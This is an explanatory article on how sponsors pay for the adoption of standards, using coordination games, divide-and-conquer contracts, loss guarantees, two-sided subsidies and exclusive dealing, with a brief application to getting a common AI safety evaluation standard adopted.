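# Paying for standards adoption: subsidies to complementary products and platforms, and their use for AI safety evaluation

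## Standards, complementary products and the problem of who adopts first

A disc player is nearly useless to a household until studios release films on the disc, and a studio earns nothing from discs until households own players. Each side would adopt the format if the other already had, so backers of a new format often pay someone to go first. They give a studio cash, sell the player below cost, or promise to cover losses. Such payments have been used in home video, video games, payment cards and other industries where products depend on one another. They may also be relevant to the newer problem of bringing a common method of safety testing for artificial intelligence (AI) into general use.

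### Why nobody wants to go first

A standard is a shared specification that lets products work together or lets people compare results. Screw threads and the layout of data on a disc are examples. A complementor is a firm whose product makes the standard more valuable, such as a studio that releases films on disc. A network effect is the rise in a product's value to one user as others adopt it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, an early formal treatment, Katz and Shapiro (1985) distinguish direct from indirect network effects. The telephone has a direct effect, since each new subscriber is one more person to call. Disc players have an indirect effect, since each new player benefits other owners only by adding a customer for the studios, which release more films as their market grows.

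Gandal (2002), in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*, writes the value of hardware $j$ to consumer $i$ as

$$U_{ij} = c_i + M_j^d, \qquad 0 < d \le 1$$

where $c_i$ is what the machine is worth on its own, $M_j$ is the number of compatible titles and $d$ sets the strength of the effect. The number of other owners does not appear, but $M_j$ grows with it. For a machine that only plays discs, $c_i$ is close to zero, so with no titles there is no reason to buy. The video cassette recorder escaped the trap because it could also record television programmes. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the field, contrast it with the playback-only machines of RCA and CBS, which failed partly because they could not record.

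The survey also models the stand-off as a game between two groups of adopters. The payoffs below are invented, with the studios' listed first and the households' second.

| | Households buy players | Households stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Studios release discs | 3, 4 | −2, 0 |
| Studios stay out | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

When both groups adopt, or neither does, neither group gains by changing its choice alone. The market can therefore stay in the bottom right corner, where neither adopts, even though everyone would prefer the top left, where both do. A subsidy of 1 to the studios does not change this, because studios that expect households to stay out would still lose 1 by releasing discs. A subsidy slightly above 2 makes releasing discs worthwhile whatever the households do, and the households then buy without a subsidy.

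This is why Farrell and Klemperer hold that small subsidies often cannot solve a chicken-and-egg problem. Small subsidies suit a different problem, which arises in a network that is already running. A household might join if the price were slightly lower, but it ignores the benefit its joining would bring to everyone else. A modest discount can correct for that if the sponsor can find the right household.

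In theory, the studios need no subsidy if they move first and households can see that they have. The households' best reply is then to buy, so the studios can count on a gain of 3. Farrell and Klemperer find this argument fairly convincing for two groups but much less so for many, because the first mover then has to trust a long chain of later adopters to watch each other and reason correctly. Treating the studios as one player is also a simplification, because no single studio can commit the rest.

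### What happens once some people have adopted

Early adoptions of a standard influence later choices. The installed base is the users and equipment already committed to a standard. Switching costs are the money, retraining or discarded equipment that changing standards would involve for those users. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep users on a standard they would not choose if they were starting afresh. Network effects strengthen lock-in because anyone who leaves also loses the benefits of sharing a standard with those who stay.

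Multihoming, which means supporting two or more rival standards at once, eases the problem of who adopts first. DVD players, like laser disc players, could not record, but many households were willing to keep a videocassette recorder beside a DVD player. Farrell and Klemperer think this let DVD succeed on picture quality where the laser disc had failed.

A market tips when a standard's lead in adoption attracts more adopters until nearly everyone uses it. Expectations can tip a market, as can actual sales. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to $r + v(y^e)$, where $r$ is the buyer's basic liking for the product and $v(y^e)$ is the value of a network of expected size $y^e$. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate, so different expectations can produce a different winner even when costs and tastes are the same.

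Excess inertia means that adoption comes later than would be best for adopters as a group. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner illustrated it with two animal analogies, which Farrell and Klemperer repeat. Horses tied to one another stay put because none expects the others to move, so they need a signal that they will all move together. Penguins at the edge of the ice all want fish, but the first one into the water runs the greatest risk from predators, so someone needs to compensate the first to dive. A market can also switch too soon, because people who move to a new standard may ignore the harm to those left on the old one.

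### Routes to a common standard

Firms can agree on a standard in a committee, a dominant firm can choose one and expect the rest to follow, or a government can mandate one. Rival standards can also compete in the market, in what *The Art of Standards Wars* (Shapiro and Varian) describes as battles for dominance between incompatible technologies. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) adds converters and multihoming, which let people work across incompatible systems when nobody agrees on a standard.

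The main trade-off is that committees reach a common standard more often than market contests do, but take longer, according to a 1988 model by Farrell and Saloner. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but may also go ahead alone, does better than either, as Gandal notes. Committees have also succeeded in practice. Sony, Toshiba and Panasonic worked with film studios led by Warner and Columbia to settle on a single DVD format before launch, to avoid another format war like the one between VHS and Betamax cassettes.

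They also stall, which some firms prefer. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even where it would raise total welfare. A market contest can end with no winner. Two incompatible systems for quadraphonic (four-channel) sound went on sale in the early 1970s, buyers feared choosing the one that would disappear, and both had failed by the middle of the decade.

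Imposing a standard avoids the deadlock, but the result depends on who imposes it and how much they know. Japan's government mandated a high-definition television standard early. The United States waited and let rival designs compete, and according to Gandal, most industry experts believe it ended up with a better system.

Payments are most obviously useful in the market contest, where each side races to sign up early adopters, but they can help on the other routes too. Committees usually lack the power to enforce the standards they publish, so somebody may still have to persuade firms to use them. A dominant firm can bear much of the cost of a transition itself if it expects to get most of the benefit. A government can pay for adoption instead of requiring it, as the US stimulus law of 2009 did with incentives for doctors to adopt standardised electronic medical records.

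Standards wars may also be less typical than their fame suggests. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study that identified 250 compatibility standards in an ordinary laptop and traced 44 percent to consortia, 36 percent to accredited standards bodies and only 20 percent to individual companies. They suspect that economists have given standards wars and dominant firms too much attention. Lessons about payments from famous standards wars could therefore apply poorly to standards written by committees.

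### What a sponsor can offer, and who the sponsor is

A sponsor is the firm, consortium, foundation or government that promotes a standard and may pay for its adoption. An inducement is anything of value that it gives for adopting. The usual forms are:

- cash, for instance to a studio for releasing films in a format;
- a discount, which can go below cost or down to zero for one group while another group pays more (economists call low early prices penetration pricing);
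- free licences, software tools or engineering help, which cut the cost of making compatible products;
- marketing, where the sponsor advertises the complementor's product along with its own;
- bundling with something people already want, as when Sony put a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console during the disc contest of 2006 to 2008;
- compute credits, meaning free time on a cloud company's machines;
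- a guarantee against loss, which pays out only if other adopters fail to appear.

The guarantee is the most elegant of these. In the game above, a sponsor could promise to pay the studios slightly more than 2 if households don't buy players. If the studios believe the promise, they release discs, households buy players, and the sponsor never has to pay. Yet Farrell and Klemperer observe that such contracts do not seem to be the norm. A new sponsor may lack the funds to honour so large a promise, and adopters may suspect that the small print lets it avoid paying. Gifts are weak in a different way, because network effects generally come from use, and a free player that nobody uses attracts no films. Sponsors may also attach conditions to their payments, above all exclusivity, which forbids the recipient to support a rival standard.

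A firm that owns a standard can lose money on early adopters and earn it back from later ones. Sellers of an open standard, which anyone may supply, cannot do this because competition holds down the later price. But ownership deters adopters, who can foresee the later price as well as the owner can. The owner can reassure them by opening the standard, as Xerox did when its researchers gave away the Ethernet networking protocol through a standards body, but this removes the income that would have repaid a subsidy. An open standard that needs early payments therefore needs a sponsor with another reason to pay, such as a consortium whose members profit from related products, or a foundation or government that values the result for its own sake.

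### The dispute over lock-in

If small early events can decide which standard wins, a small early payment might decide it too, and might lock in a bad standard. Economists have argued over whether early events have this effect since *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used the typewriter keyboard as its example. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival layouts were on sale. Then touch typing arrived, adapted from the outset to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout employers already had, which gave employers a reason to keep buying it. Because it was cheaper for manufacturers to rearrange keys than for typists to retrain, the main makers of rival machines came round to offering QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

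David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the later Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Brian Arthur's 1989 model provides the general mechanism. As Farrell and Klemperer describe it, adopters with different tastes arrive one at a time and benefit only from adoptions already made. If chance gives one technology a large enough lead, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose the leader, and so does everyone after them. The assumption that adopters ignore the future is extreme, but the better technology can still lose without it, because patient adopters who predict future sales from past ones give an early lead even more weight.

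Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reply that proven cases are rare and that the leading one, QWERTY, is weak. They judge the technical evidence against QWERTY to be mixed, and consistent with a disadvantage of perhaps a few percent. With a penalty that small, a trained typist could sensibly decline to retrain even without network effects. They also argue that success in software has followed product quality. In a 2009 laboratory study, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog essay on the keyboard's history, quotes their conclusion.

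Farrell and Klemperer respond by estimating what new typists, who have nothing to unlearn, lose by choosing QWERTY. If typing takes a fifth of their working time and QWERTY is 5 percent slower, they forgo about 1 percent of earnings, so compatibility must be worth at least that much to them. The estimate depends on the 5 percent figure, which is disputed.

Neil Kay's work shows how hard the QWERTY case is to settle. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay read his tests as strong support for David's arguments. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that QWERTY was no accident and was close to the best possible layout for the machine it was built for. Neighbouring typebars on that machine tended to jam. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, QWERTY puts consecutive letters on neighbouring bars 146 times, compared with 2,358 times for the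 Dvorak layout. This is good evidence against the claim that the layout arose by chance. It is weaker evidence against lock-in, because David's complaint was that the layout outlived the machine that needed it. Galbraith and Kay offer other explanations for its survival.

A clean test would randomly give an early lead to one of two standards that clearly differ in quality, but Farrell and Simcoe note that anything like this is hard to find outside a laboratory. They add that even if contests usually pick the better standard, adoption can still come at the wrong time. This point matters more for payments than the keyboard example does, because a sponsor who thinks the better standard usually wins can still have reason to pay for earlier adoption if it thinks adoption can come too late.

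### A standard for testing AI systems

Farrell and Simcoe count about 43 percent of the 2006 catalogue of American National Standards as compatibility standards, which exist to make products fit together. Much of the rest concerns safety and the measurement of performance. An AI safety evaluation standard would belong with the latter, as a shared specification of how to test an AI system for dangerous capabilities or failures and how to report the results. Any network effect would come mainly through comparison, because a single report in a common format is little help in judging whether a system is safer than its rivals, but a reader can use reports on many systems to rank them.

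Three groups would have to adopt the specification. Evaluators, which test AI systems, would have to build their tests and write their reports to it. Cloud hosts, which serve AI systems from their data centres, would have to run the tests or give evaluators the access to do so, and perhaps display the results beside the systems they offer. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, such as hospitals and banks, would have to ask for the results and consider them when choosing a system. An evaluator that retools before any deployer asks for the new reports is in much the same position as a studio that releases discs before anyone owns a player.

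## Models of one sponsor paying for adoption

*Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) models the advantage a standard has when its owner can recover early losses from later adopters.

Suppose a disc player costs 10 to make. First-year buyers value it at 8, because few films are out yet. Second-year buyers value it at 15 if people bought players in the first year, and at 8 if they did not. A firm with the sole right to make the player can charge 8 in the first year, losing 2 on each player, and 15 in the second, making 5 on each. If equal numbers buy in each year, the firm makes a net 3 on every two players sold. When anyone may make the player, competition holds the price at 10 in both years, so nobody buys in the first year and therefore nobody buys in the second. A manufacturer that charged 8 in the first year could not recover its loss, because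 competitors would undercut it when it tried to charge 15 in the second.

The same gain of 3 per pair is possible without an owner, but it would go to the second-year buyers, who are not there in the first year to pay for it. A foundation or government could pay the 2 on their behalf, but it would not get the money back. Katz and Shapiro find that a technology with a sponsor can beat a better one that has none, so an owner's willingness to subsidise a technology does not prove that the technology is good.

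In this example, each first-year buyer valued the player at 8 regardless of what the other first-year buyers did. A sponsor's task is harder when early adopters each wait to see what the others do.

### Divide and conquer

Three firms, A, B and C, are deciding whether to adopt a standard. Adopting costs each firm 10, and each adopter gains 6 for every other firm that adopts. If all three adopt, each gains 12 and ends up 2 ahead. If none adopts, each gets 0, and a firm that adopted alone would lose 10. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no firm can do better by changing its choice alone, so the firms can get stuck at 0 just as the studios and households could.

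To rule out the bad outcome, a sponsor has to make at least one firm willing to adopt alone. That takes a payment of 10 (plus a tiny sum to break the tie, ignored here and below). If the sponsor offers this to A, B can count on A's adoption, which is worth 6 to B, so an offer of 4 is enough for B. C can count on both A and B, which is worth 12 to C, so C needs no payment. The sponsor pays 14 in total.

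| Firm | Payment | Result if only the firms above it also adopt | Result if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In this strategy, called divide and conquer, the sponsor pays some adopters enough that they will join regardless of what the others do, so the rest join for little or nothing. If the sponsor could also charge C a fee of 2, the total would fall to 12.

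Offering every firm the same amount costs much more. If each firm gets 9 for adopting, whatever the others do, a firm that expects to be the only adopter still loses 1, so the bad outcome remains possible. To rule it out, the sponsor must offer each firm 10, for a total of 30.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined both restrictions, that the sponsor cannot steer adopters to the outcome it prefers and that it must offer everyone the same contract. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, summarises a general result from Segal's paper. When each adopter becomes keener to adopt as others do, any set of offers that leaves the sponsor's target as the only equilibrium must work through a chain like the one from A to B to C. The payments are therefore unequal even when the firms are identical. Winter (2004) found a similar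 result for incentives within organisations.

Equal offers are so expensive because the sponsor wants to be certain of adoption. Suppose instead that each firm thinks zero, one and two other adopters are equally likely. It then expects to gain 6, so an offer of 4 is enough. Three such offers cost 12, which is less than the 14 for divide and conquer without a fee. The sponsor takes a risk, though, because a firm that was sure the others would stay out would still lose 6 by accepting the offer.

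Chan works out how pessimistic a sponsor must be for divide and conquer to be its best policy. The threshold is potential maximisation, a rule game theorists use to predict which of several equilibria players will reach. In the three-firm example, it amounts to treating every number of other adopters as equally likely. A sponsor at least that pessimistic cannot do better than divide and conquer, provided it can charge C the fee of 2. A more optimistic sponsor may do better with a different policy.

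Some evidence supports pessimism. Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, cite laboratory experiments by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper in which even small groups got stuck in the worst outcome because members doubted whether others would take part.

The firms must also be able to see one another's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide and conquer can arise with public offers but not with private ones, if a firm that receives a surprising offer assumes that the others received the offers it expected. The three-firm example suggests why. If the firms expect everyone to adopt, the sponsor has no reason to pay A, since A would adopt anyway. If they expect nobody to adopt, a secret payment of 10 to A does not persuade B, which still expects A to stay out and so also needs 10.

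A sponsor that can get the adoption it wants may still choose too much or too little. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) covers company takeovers, debt restructuring, exclusive contracts and network goods in one model. With public offers, the distortion depends on how each agreement affects those who do not sign. If adoption harms the firms that stay out, firms will join for less, and the sponsor gains by getting too many to adopt. An exclusive contract can have this effect when it deters a rival supplier from entering the market. If firms that stay out benefit from the adoption of others, they demand more to join, and too few adopt. Neither distortion arises in the three-firm example, because a firm that stays out gets 0 whatever the others do.

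### Whom to pay first

When firms are identical, the order of payment does not affect the total paid. Real adopters differ, and Bernstein and Winter work out the best order for that case, using standards as one of their examples.

In a hypothetical example, adopting a sponsor's disc format costs a large studio and a small studio 10 each. The small studio gains 9 if the large one adopts, because the large studio's films sell players. The large studio gains only 3 if the small one adopts. If the sponsor secures the large studio first, it pays that studio 10 and the small one 1, for a total of 11. If it starts with the small studio, it pays that studio 10 and the large one 7, for a total of 17. The sponsor should pay the large studio first because the small studio gains more from the large one's adoption than the other way around.

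Bernstein and Winter apply this comparison to every pair of adopters. Firm $i$ ranks above firm $j$ if $j$ gains more from $i$'s adoption than $i$ gains from $j$'s. If the comparisons are consistent, they produce a single order, and the sponsor pays each firm just enough that it would join if only the firms above it had joined. The comparisons can also form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The sponsor then overrides the comparisons that are least expensive to override, which is essentially how the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785 to rank election candidates.

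The top-ranked firm need not be the one whose participation benefits the others most. In Bernstein and Winter's example of four agents who would each need 20 to join alone, the cheapest set of payments that guarantees full participation is 20, 17, 14 and 10, and the agent who receives 20 is not the one who brings the others the greatest total benefit. An agent that greatly benefits others can still rank below one that it depends on.

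When the comparisons are consistent, the sponsor's total cost is

$$V = nc - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(K_{\text{agg}} + K_{\text{asym}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of adopters, $c$ is what each would need to join alone, $K_{\text{agg}}$ is the sum of all the benefits that adopters bring one another, and $K_{\text{asym}}$ adds up, over all pairs, the gap between what each member of the pair gains from the other. For the two studios, $nc$ is 20, the benefits sum to 12 and the gap is 6, which gives 11. If each studio gained 6 from the other, the benefits would still sum to 12 but the gap would be 0, and the cost would rise to 14. One-sided dependence therefore makes adoption cheaper to buy. The formula allows the sponsor to charge as well as pay, so for the three identical firms it gives 12.

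Bernstein and Winter find a real-world parallel in shopping malls, using data that Gould, Pashigian and Prendergast collected on more than 2,500 stores in 35 large American malls. Anchor stores, such as nationally known department stores, bring in customers for the smaller shops around them. The anchors occupy over 58 percent of the leasable space but pay only 10 percent of the rent. That pattern fits the model, though a large tenant might also get a low rent because it takes so much space or bargains well.

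Chan's ranking rule covers a narrower class of networks but is simpler to apply. It divides how much each adopter values the others by how much the others value it, and the sponsor pays the adopter with the lowest ratio first. The number of connections an adopter has does not in itself affect its rank, because a firm with many partners both brings benefits to all of them and receives benefits from all of them, and these effects cancel out. The usual advice in much of the economics of networks is instead to favour the best-connected.

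Bernstein and Winter note that a slight change in how much others value a firm can move it up the ranking and raise its payment sharply, so a firm may benefit from investing in becoming more attractive to the others. An irreplaceable firm might also hold out for a larger payment, but the models exclude this possibility by assuming that the sponsor makes take-it-or-leave-it offers.

### Promising to cover losses

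A guarantee against loss can achieve the same result for much less. Suppose the sponsor promises each of the three firms 10 if it adopts alone, 4 if one other firm adopts and nothing if both others do. An adopter then gets 0 if it adopts alone or with one other firm, and 2 if all three adopt, so it cannot lose money. All three therefore adopt, and the sponsor pays nothing.

*Adoption externalities as public goods* (Dybvig and Spatt, 1983) studied this kind of intervention by governments. *Multiple Equilibria* (Dybvig, 2023), the written version of Dybvig's Nobel lecture, compares it with insurance for bank deposits. Depositors rush to withdraw their money when they expect others to do so, because the bank will run out of cash. If the government guarantees the deposits, nobody has a reason to rush, and the guarantee costs nothing when the bank's assets are sound. Guaranteeing a minimum number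 of adopters works the same way for a telephone network or a unit of measurement. Dybvig contrasts this guarantee with Jeffrey Rohlfs's 1974 proposal to give early telephone subscribers a discount, which costs money even when it succeeds.

The guarantee also treats every firm alike, so a government agency that cannot justify paying A 10 and C nothing could still offer it.

A sponsor with more bargaining power could even make a profit. Bernstein and Winter describe a contract that pays an adopter its full cost if anyone else stays out, but charges it for the benefits of the network if everyone joins. In the three-firm example, the sponsor would promise each adopter 10 if any other firm stayed out and charge each 2 if all joined. All three would join, and the sponsor would collect 6. They report no sign in the mall data of rents that depend on which other stores sign, which fits Farrell and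 Klemperer's observation that such contracts are unusual. Bernstein and Winter suggest that such contracts may be rare because they are complex, especially where parties join at different times and stay for years.

A guarantee against low adoption does not bring in people who stay out of a running network because they ignore the benefit their joining would bring to others. Dybvig and Spatt have a separate scheme for these people. Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, points out that this scheme costs money, unlike the guarantee.

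### Which side to subsidise

Many standards connect two groups, such as studios and households, and the sponsor must choose which group to pay. Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien showed in 2003 how a matchmaking service with sceptical users could subsidise one group and recover the money from the other.

Suppose a format needs 10 studios and 1,000 households. Each household that joins is worth $1 to every studio, and each studio that joins is worth $3 to every household. If the sponsor covers the studios' costs so that they join however many households do, the households gain $3 from each of the 10,000 pairs of one studio and one household, or $30,000 in total. The sponsor can charge them up to that amount less their costs of joining. If it covers the households' costs instead, the studios gain only $10,000. Either way, the sponsor effectively bears both groups' costs, so it does better by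 subsidising the studios.

The sponsor should subsidise whichever group matters more to the other. The sizes of the groups do not affect this choice, because the number of pairs is the same counted from either side. Chan's ratio leads to the same choice, and Chan had already applied this approach to two-sided markets in 2021.

All this assumes the sponsor can charge the other side. The sponsor of an open standard, whether for discs or for AI safety evaluation, may be unable to charge anyone. If so, it should start with the side that costs less to bring in, as long as the other side will follow without payment.

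A launch subsidy can stop once both sides have joined, but some subsidies are worth paying permanently. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole's 2003 model of payment cards drew attention to how a platform divides its charges between two sides. Later models applied the idea to membership fees. In a simple version, the most profitable fee for a studio is

$$p_S = f_S - b_H n_H + m_S$$

where $f_S$ is the owner's cost of serving the studio, $b_H$ is what one studio is worth to each household, $n_H$ is the number of households, and $m_S$ is the usual monopoly mark-up, which is smaller when studios are more sensitive to price. In the example above, one more studio lets the owner charge 1,000 households $3 more each. If serving the studio costs $500 and the mark-up is $1,000, the fee is −$1,500, so the owner pays the studio $1,500 to join.

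Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne showed in 2005 that a firm can profit from permanently giving a product away, even if it has no competitors, and that either content makers or consumers can be the side that gets it free. These pricing rules work only if each side expects the other to join. In the formula, $n_H$ is the number of households a studio can count on, which may be zero before launch. An owner that set its fees by the formula could still attract neither studios nor households, so it may first need to offer a launch subsidy or a guarantee.

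### Where the models break down

Every payment in the three-firm example depends on the sponsor knowing that adoption costs 10. If adoption costs A 12, A refuses the 10, B then refuses the 4, and nobody adopts. To be safe against costs of 12, the sponsor would have to offer 12, 6 and 0, a total of 18, which is 4 more than necessary if the true cost is 10. The firms know their own costs better than the sponsor does and have an incentive to exaggerate them.

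A guarantee is also no longer free when costs are uncertain. Suppose each firm has an independent 10 percent chance of finding adoption impossibly expensive. The sponsor then has to pay whenever one or two of the firms drop out. In the example, its expected bill is about 2.2, still far below 14, but it can no longer promise its backers that the money won't be spent.

Park proposes a different scheme for this situation. Every adopter pays a fee, and the adopters share a fixed prize, so each gets a bigger share when fewer join. With a fee of 8 and a prize of 24, a lone adopter in the three-firm example would receive 16 after the fee, and two adopters would receive 4 each. Three adopters would just get their fees back, and the sponsor would break even. Nobody loses by adopting. When the sponsor does not know who will join, it can set the fee so that a surplus when many adopt covers the loss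 when few do. Park shows that a sponsor can use such a scheme, at no cost on average, to reach the highest level of adoption that would sustain itself without help.

A profit-making sponsor stops below that level, because it earns more by charging fewer adopters a higher price. A sponsor seeking the best outcome for everyone would go above that level, at a loss. Park also assumes that adopters' preferences are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows. The sponsor of a new standard may know little about this distribution, and one unforeseen technical difficulty could raise every firm's costs at once.

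Doubt about whether the sponsor will pay weakens a guarantee more than a cash payment. Suppose a firm would lose 10 by adopting alone and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sponsor will honour its promise to cover the loss. Its expected compensation is only 8, so it will stay out if it expects the others to, and it is again possible that no firm adopts. The sponsor could raise the expected compensation to 10 by promising a lone adopter 12.5, but firms may find a larger promise even harder to believe.

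A partial guarantee has the same weakness. When the Continental Illinois bank failed, Dybvig writes, many uninsured depositors withdrew their money, and regulators then covered most of the deposits anyway. The regulators bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of its benefit. A standards sponsor could address this by placing the money with a third party in advance. In the three-firm example, 10 would cover every possible claim, and the sponsor would get it all back if everyone adopted.

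A promise that depends on everyone joining works poorly when there are many adopters. Segal's 1999 paper considers agents who occasionally fail to respond for reasons unrelated to the offer, such as an acceptance lost in the mail. If each adopter has a 1 percent chance of such a failure, three adopters will all respond about 97 percent of the time. With 1,000 adopters, the chance that all respond is less than 1 in 20,000, so a guarantee that pays out unless everyone joins will almost certainly pay out. A sponsor could lower the threshold to perhaps 900 adopters, but the standard must then be worth adopting in a network of that size.

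Finally, the models treat adoption as a single act that the sponsor can observe. In practice a firm may take the money, do the minimum and never use the standard. Suppose A can install the standard without using it for 1 instead of 10, and that only firms that use the standard gain from other adopters or benefit them. A then keeps 9 of its payment of 10 whatever the others do. Genuine use would leave it with 12 if both other firms adopt, 6 if one does and 0 if neither does. A therefore uses the standard only if it is fairly confident that both others will follow, although the payment of 10 was meant to make it adopt whatever it expected them to do. If B foresees this, it turns down the offer of 4. Paying for evidence of use, such as films released on the format, would restore A's incentive, but the sponsor would have to define what counts as use and pay someone to check.

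## Models and laboratory tests of rival sponsors and exclusive deals

A sponsor with no competitor needs to pay a studio only enough to cover the studio's cost of joining. When the sponsors of two disc formats want the same studio, the studio can also hold out for whatever the other sponsor would have paid. The studio's support is worth more to each sponsor too, because the one that gets it keeps it from the other.

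Suppose two formats, Red and Blue, compete for three equally important studios. Each studio can support only one format, and households will buy players only for the format that gets two studios. Red is the better format. Its sponsor would earn 30 by winning, and Blue's would earn 24. The studios have no costs or preferences, so each signs with the higher bidder.

| Studios already signed | Most that Red would bid for the next | Most that Blue would bid | Winner and price |
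|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 18 | Red, 18 |
| One with Red | 24 | 0 | Red, 0 |
| One with Blue | 6 | 24 | Blue, 6 |
| One with each | 30 | 24 | Red, 24 |

The last studio to commit gets the highest price when the other two have split between the formats, because its choice then decides the contest. Blue's sponsor will bid up to 24 for it, so Red's sponsor has to pay 24 and keeps only 6. If the first two studios had chosen the same format, the third would get nothing.

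The sponsors' expectations about that bidding war determine what they pay for the first two studios. Once Blue has one studio, the second is worth only 6 to Red's sponsor, who would still have to pay 24 for the third. Blue's sponsor can win the contest with the second studio, so it pays 6 and keeps 18. A head start of one studio is therefore enough for the worse format to win. If both formats are ready at the same time, Red's sponsor pays 18 for the first studio and gets the next for nothing, since Blue's sponsor knows it would lose the bidding for the third. Neither sponsor pays 24 if both can foresee all this, but one ends up paying it when they misjudge each other.

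Quality affects which standard wins here only through what a sponsor can earn from it. If Red were an open standard that would bring its sponsor 5 instead of 30, Blue would win even after losing the first studio.

### Taking adopters from a rival network

Adopters who already belong to a rival network are harder to win, because they give up its benefits when they leave. Aoyagi (2013), in *Bertrand Competition under Network Externalities*, works out what a seller must offer to take them one at a time. Each buyer in the model benefits only from its neighbours, meaning the others it deals with, and only if they use the same product. The buyer will switch at a price $p$ if

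$$p < \min\{\,v_s - v_{d-s} + q,\; v_s\,\}$$

where $d$ is the buyer's number of neighbours, $s$ is how many of them have already switched, $v_n$ is the value of either product when $n$ neighbours use it, and $q$ is the rival's price. The first term makes switching better than staying, and the second makes it better than buying nothing.

In an example with five firms that all deal with one another, each partner on the same standard is worth 2 to a firm. All five start on a rival's standard, which is free. The first firm to switch loses benefits of 8 and gains none, so it needs a payment of 8. The second needs 4, and the third will switch for nothing. The fourth would pay up to 4 to switch and the fifth up to 8. Getting all five to switch therefore costs the new sponsor 12 and brings in at most 12. With no rival in the market, the first firm would have needed no payment, because adopting a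 standard costs a firm nothing here.

Aoyagi shows that when each extra neighbour adds the same value, giving the product away to everyone can be an equilibrium on any network. This is consistent with the raid's failure to make a profit. A sponsor who cannot charge the later firms, as with an open standard, loses 12 on the same raid.

Aoyagi finds that when a market has two sides and each extra neighbour adds roughly the same value, there is an equilibrium in which one seller serves everyone, subsidising one side and charging the other. Each buyer's subsidy or charge is roughly proportional to their number of links. In Chan's single-sponsor model, the number of links did not in itself affect an adopter's rank. Links affect prices in Aoyagi's model because the winning seller has to protect some buyers from the rival's inducements. If buyers fall into two clusters and deal mainly within their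 own, the market can stay divided, with each seller keeping one cluster and making a profit.

Both sellers in this model publish all their prices and can charge each buyer a different one. Aoyagi thinks this is closer to markets with a few business customers than to consumer markets, so the model fits bidding for studios better than selling players to households.

### Paying buyers to keep a rival out

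The first sponsor to arrive can sign exclusive contracts before a rival can bid. Chicago school economists argued from the 1950s that no rational firm would use such contracts merely to keep out a competitor. Buyers usually lose more from a monopoly than the monopolist gains, so the monopolist could not afford to compensate them. In 1991 Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley published a model in which the monopolist does not have to compensate every buyer, and Segal and Michael Whinston developed it further in 2000. Economists call the practice naked exclusion because the contract's only purpose is to keep out a competitor.

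In a simple example, an incumbent sells to three buyers, and a rival could serve them better. The rival has fixed costs and will enter only if at least two buyers are free to buy from it. If it stays out, the incumbent earns 6 from each buyer and each buyer loses 8. The incumbent cannot compensate all three buyers for signing exclusive contracts, because their losses total 24 and its gain is only 18. But it needs only two of them to sign, so it can pay two buyers 8 each, spending 16 to protect 18, while the third loses 8 and gets nothing.

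If the incumbent has to make every buyer the same offer, it cannot be sure of excluding the rival. Suppose it offers each of the three buyers 1. A buyer who expects the other two to sign may as well take the money, because the rival will stay out anyway. A buyer who expects the other two to refuse will also refuse, because signing would leave it paying the incumbent's price while the others bought from the rival. Exclusion therefore depends on whether the buyers trust one another to refuse.

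The incumbent can remove even this obstacle, and nearly all the cost, by approaching the buyers one at a time. If the first buyer refuses, the incumbent can still pay each of the other two 8 and come out 2 ahead. Refusing would not save the first buyer from the monopoly, so it signs for almost nothing. The second buyer does the same, because the incumbent could pay the third 8 instead. The incumbent keeps nearly all of the 18.

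The first buyer is in a weak position because the incumbent is willing to spend 16. If the incumbent earned only 5 from each buyer, exclusion would be worth 15 to it, and it would give up if the first buyer refused. The first buyer could then demand 8. The incumbent would pay that, sign the second buyer for almost nothing and keep 7.

### Exclusive deals in a network market

The rival in that example needs two buyers to cover its fixed costs. Doganoglu and Wright, in *Exclusive dealing with network effects*, show that network effects can produce the same result without fixed costs. Their model also leaves out mistrust, since users always coordinate on whatever is best for those choosing at the time.

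Suppose belonging to the incumbent's network is worth $40 to each user if everyone joins, and belonging to an entrant's better network is worth $50. Smaller networks are worth proportionately less. The incumbent signs half the users before the entrant arrives. The entrant can now offer the other half a network of at most half the users, worth $25, while the incumbent can offer them the full $40. Even if the entrant sells at cost, the incumbent can charge these users up to $15 above cost. In Doganoglu and Wright's notation, the entrant's advantage is $\alpha$ and the strength of the incumbent's network effect is $\beta$, and the incumbent wins the remaining users once it has signed more than

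$$n_1 = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

of the total. Here that is 10/50, or 20 percent.

The incumbent can also sign the early users by pricing only slightly below cost. If they all refused, the entrant would win the market and charge an extra $10 for a network worth $10 more, leaving them no better off than if they had bought from the incumbent at cost. Everyone ends up on the worse network, but only the late users are worse off as a result.

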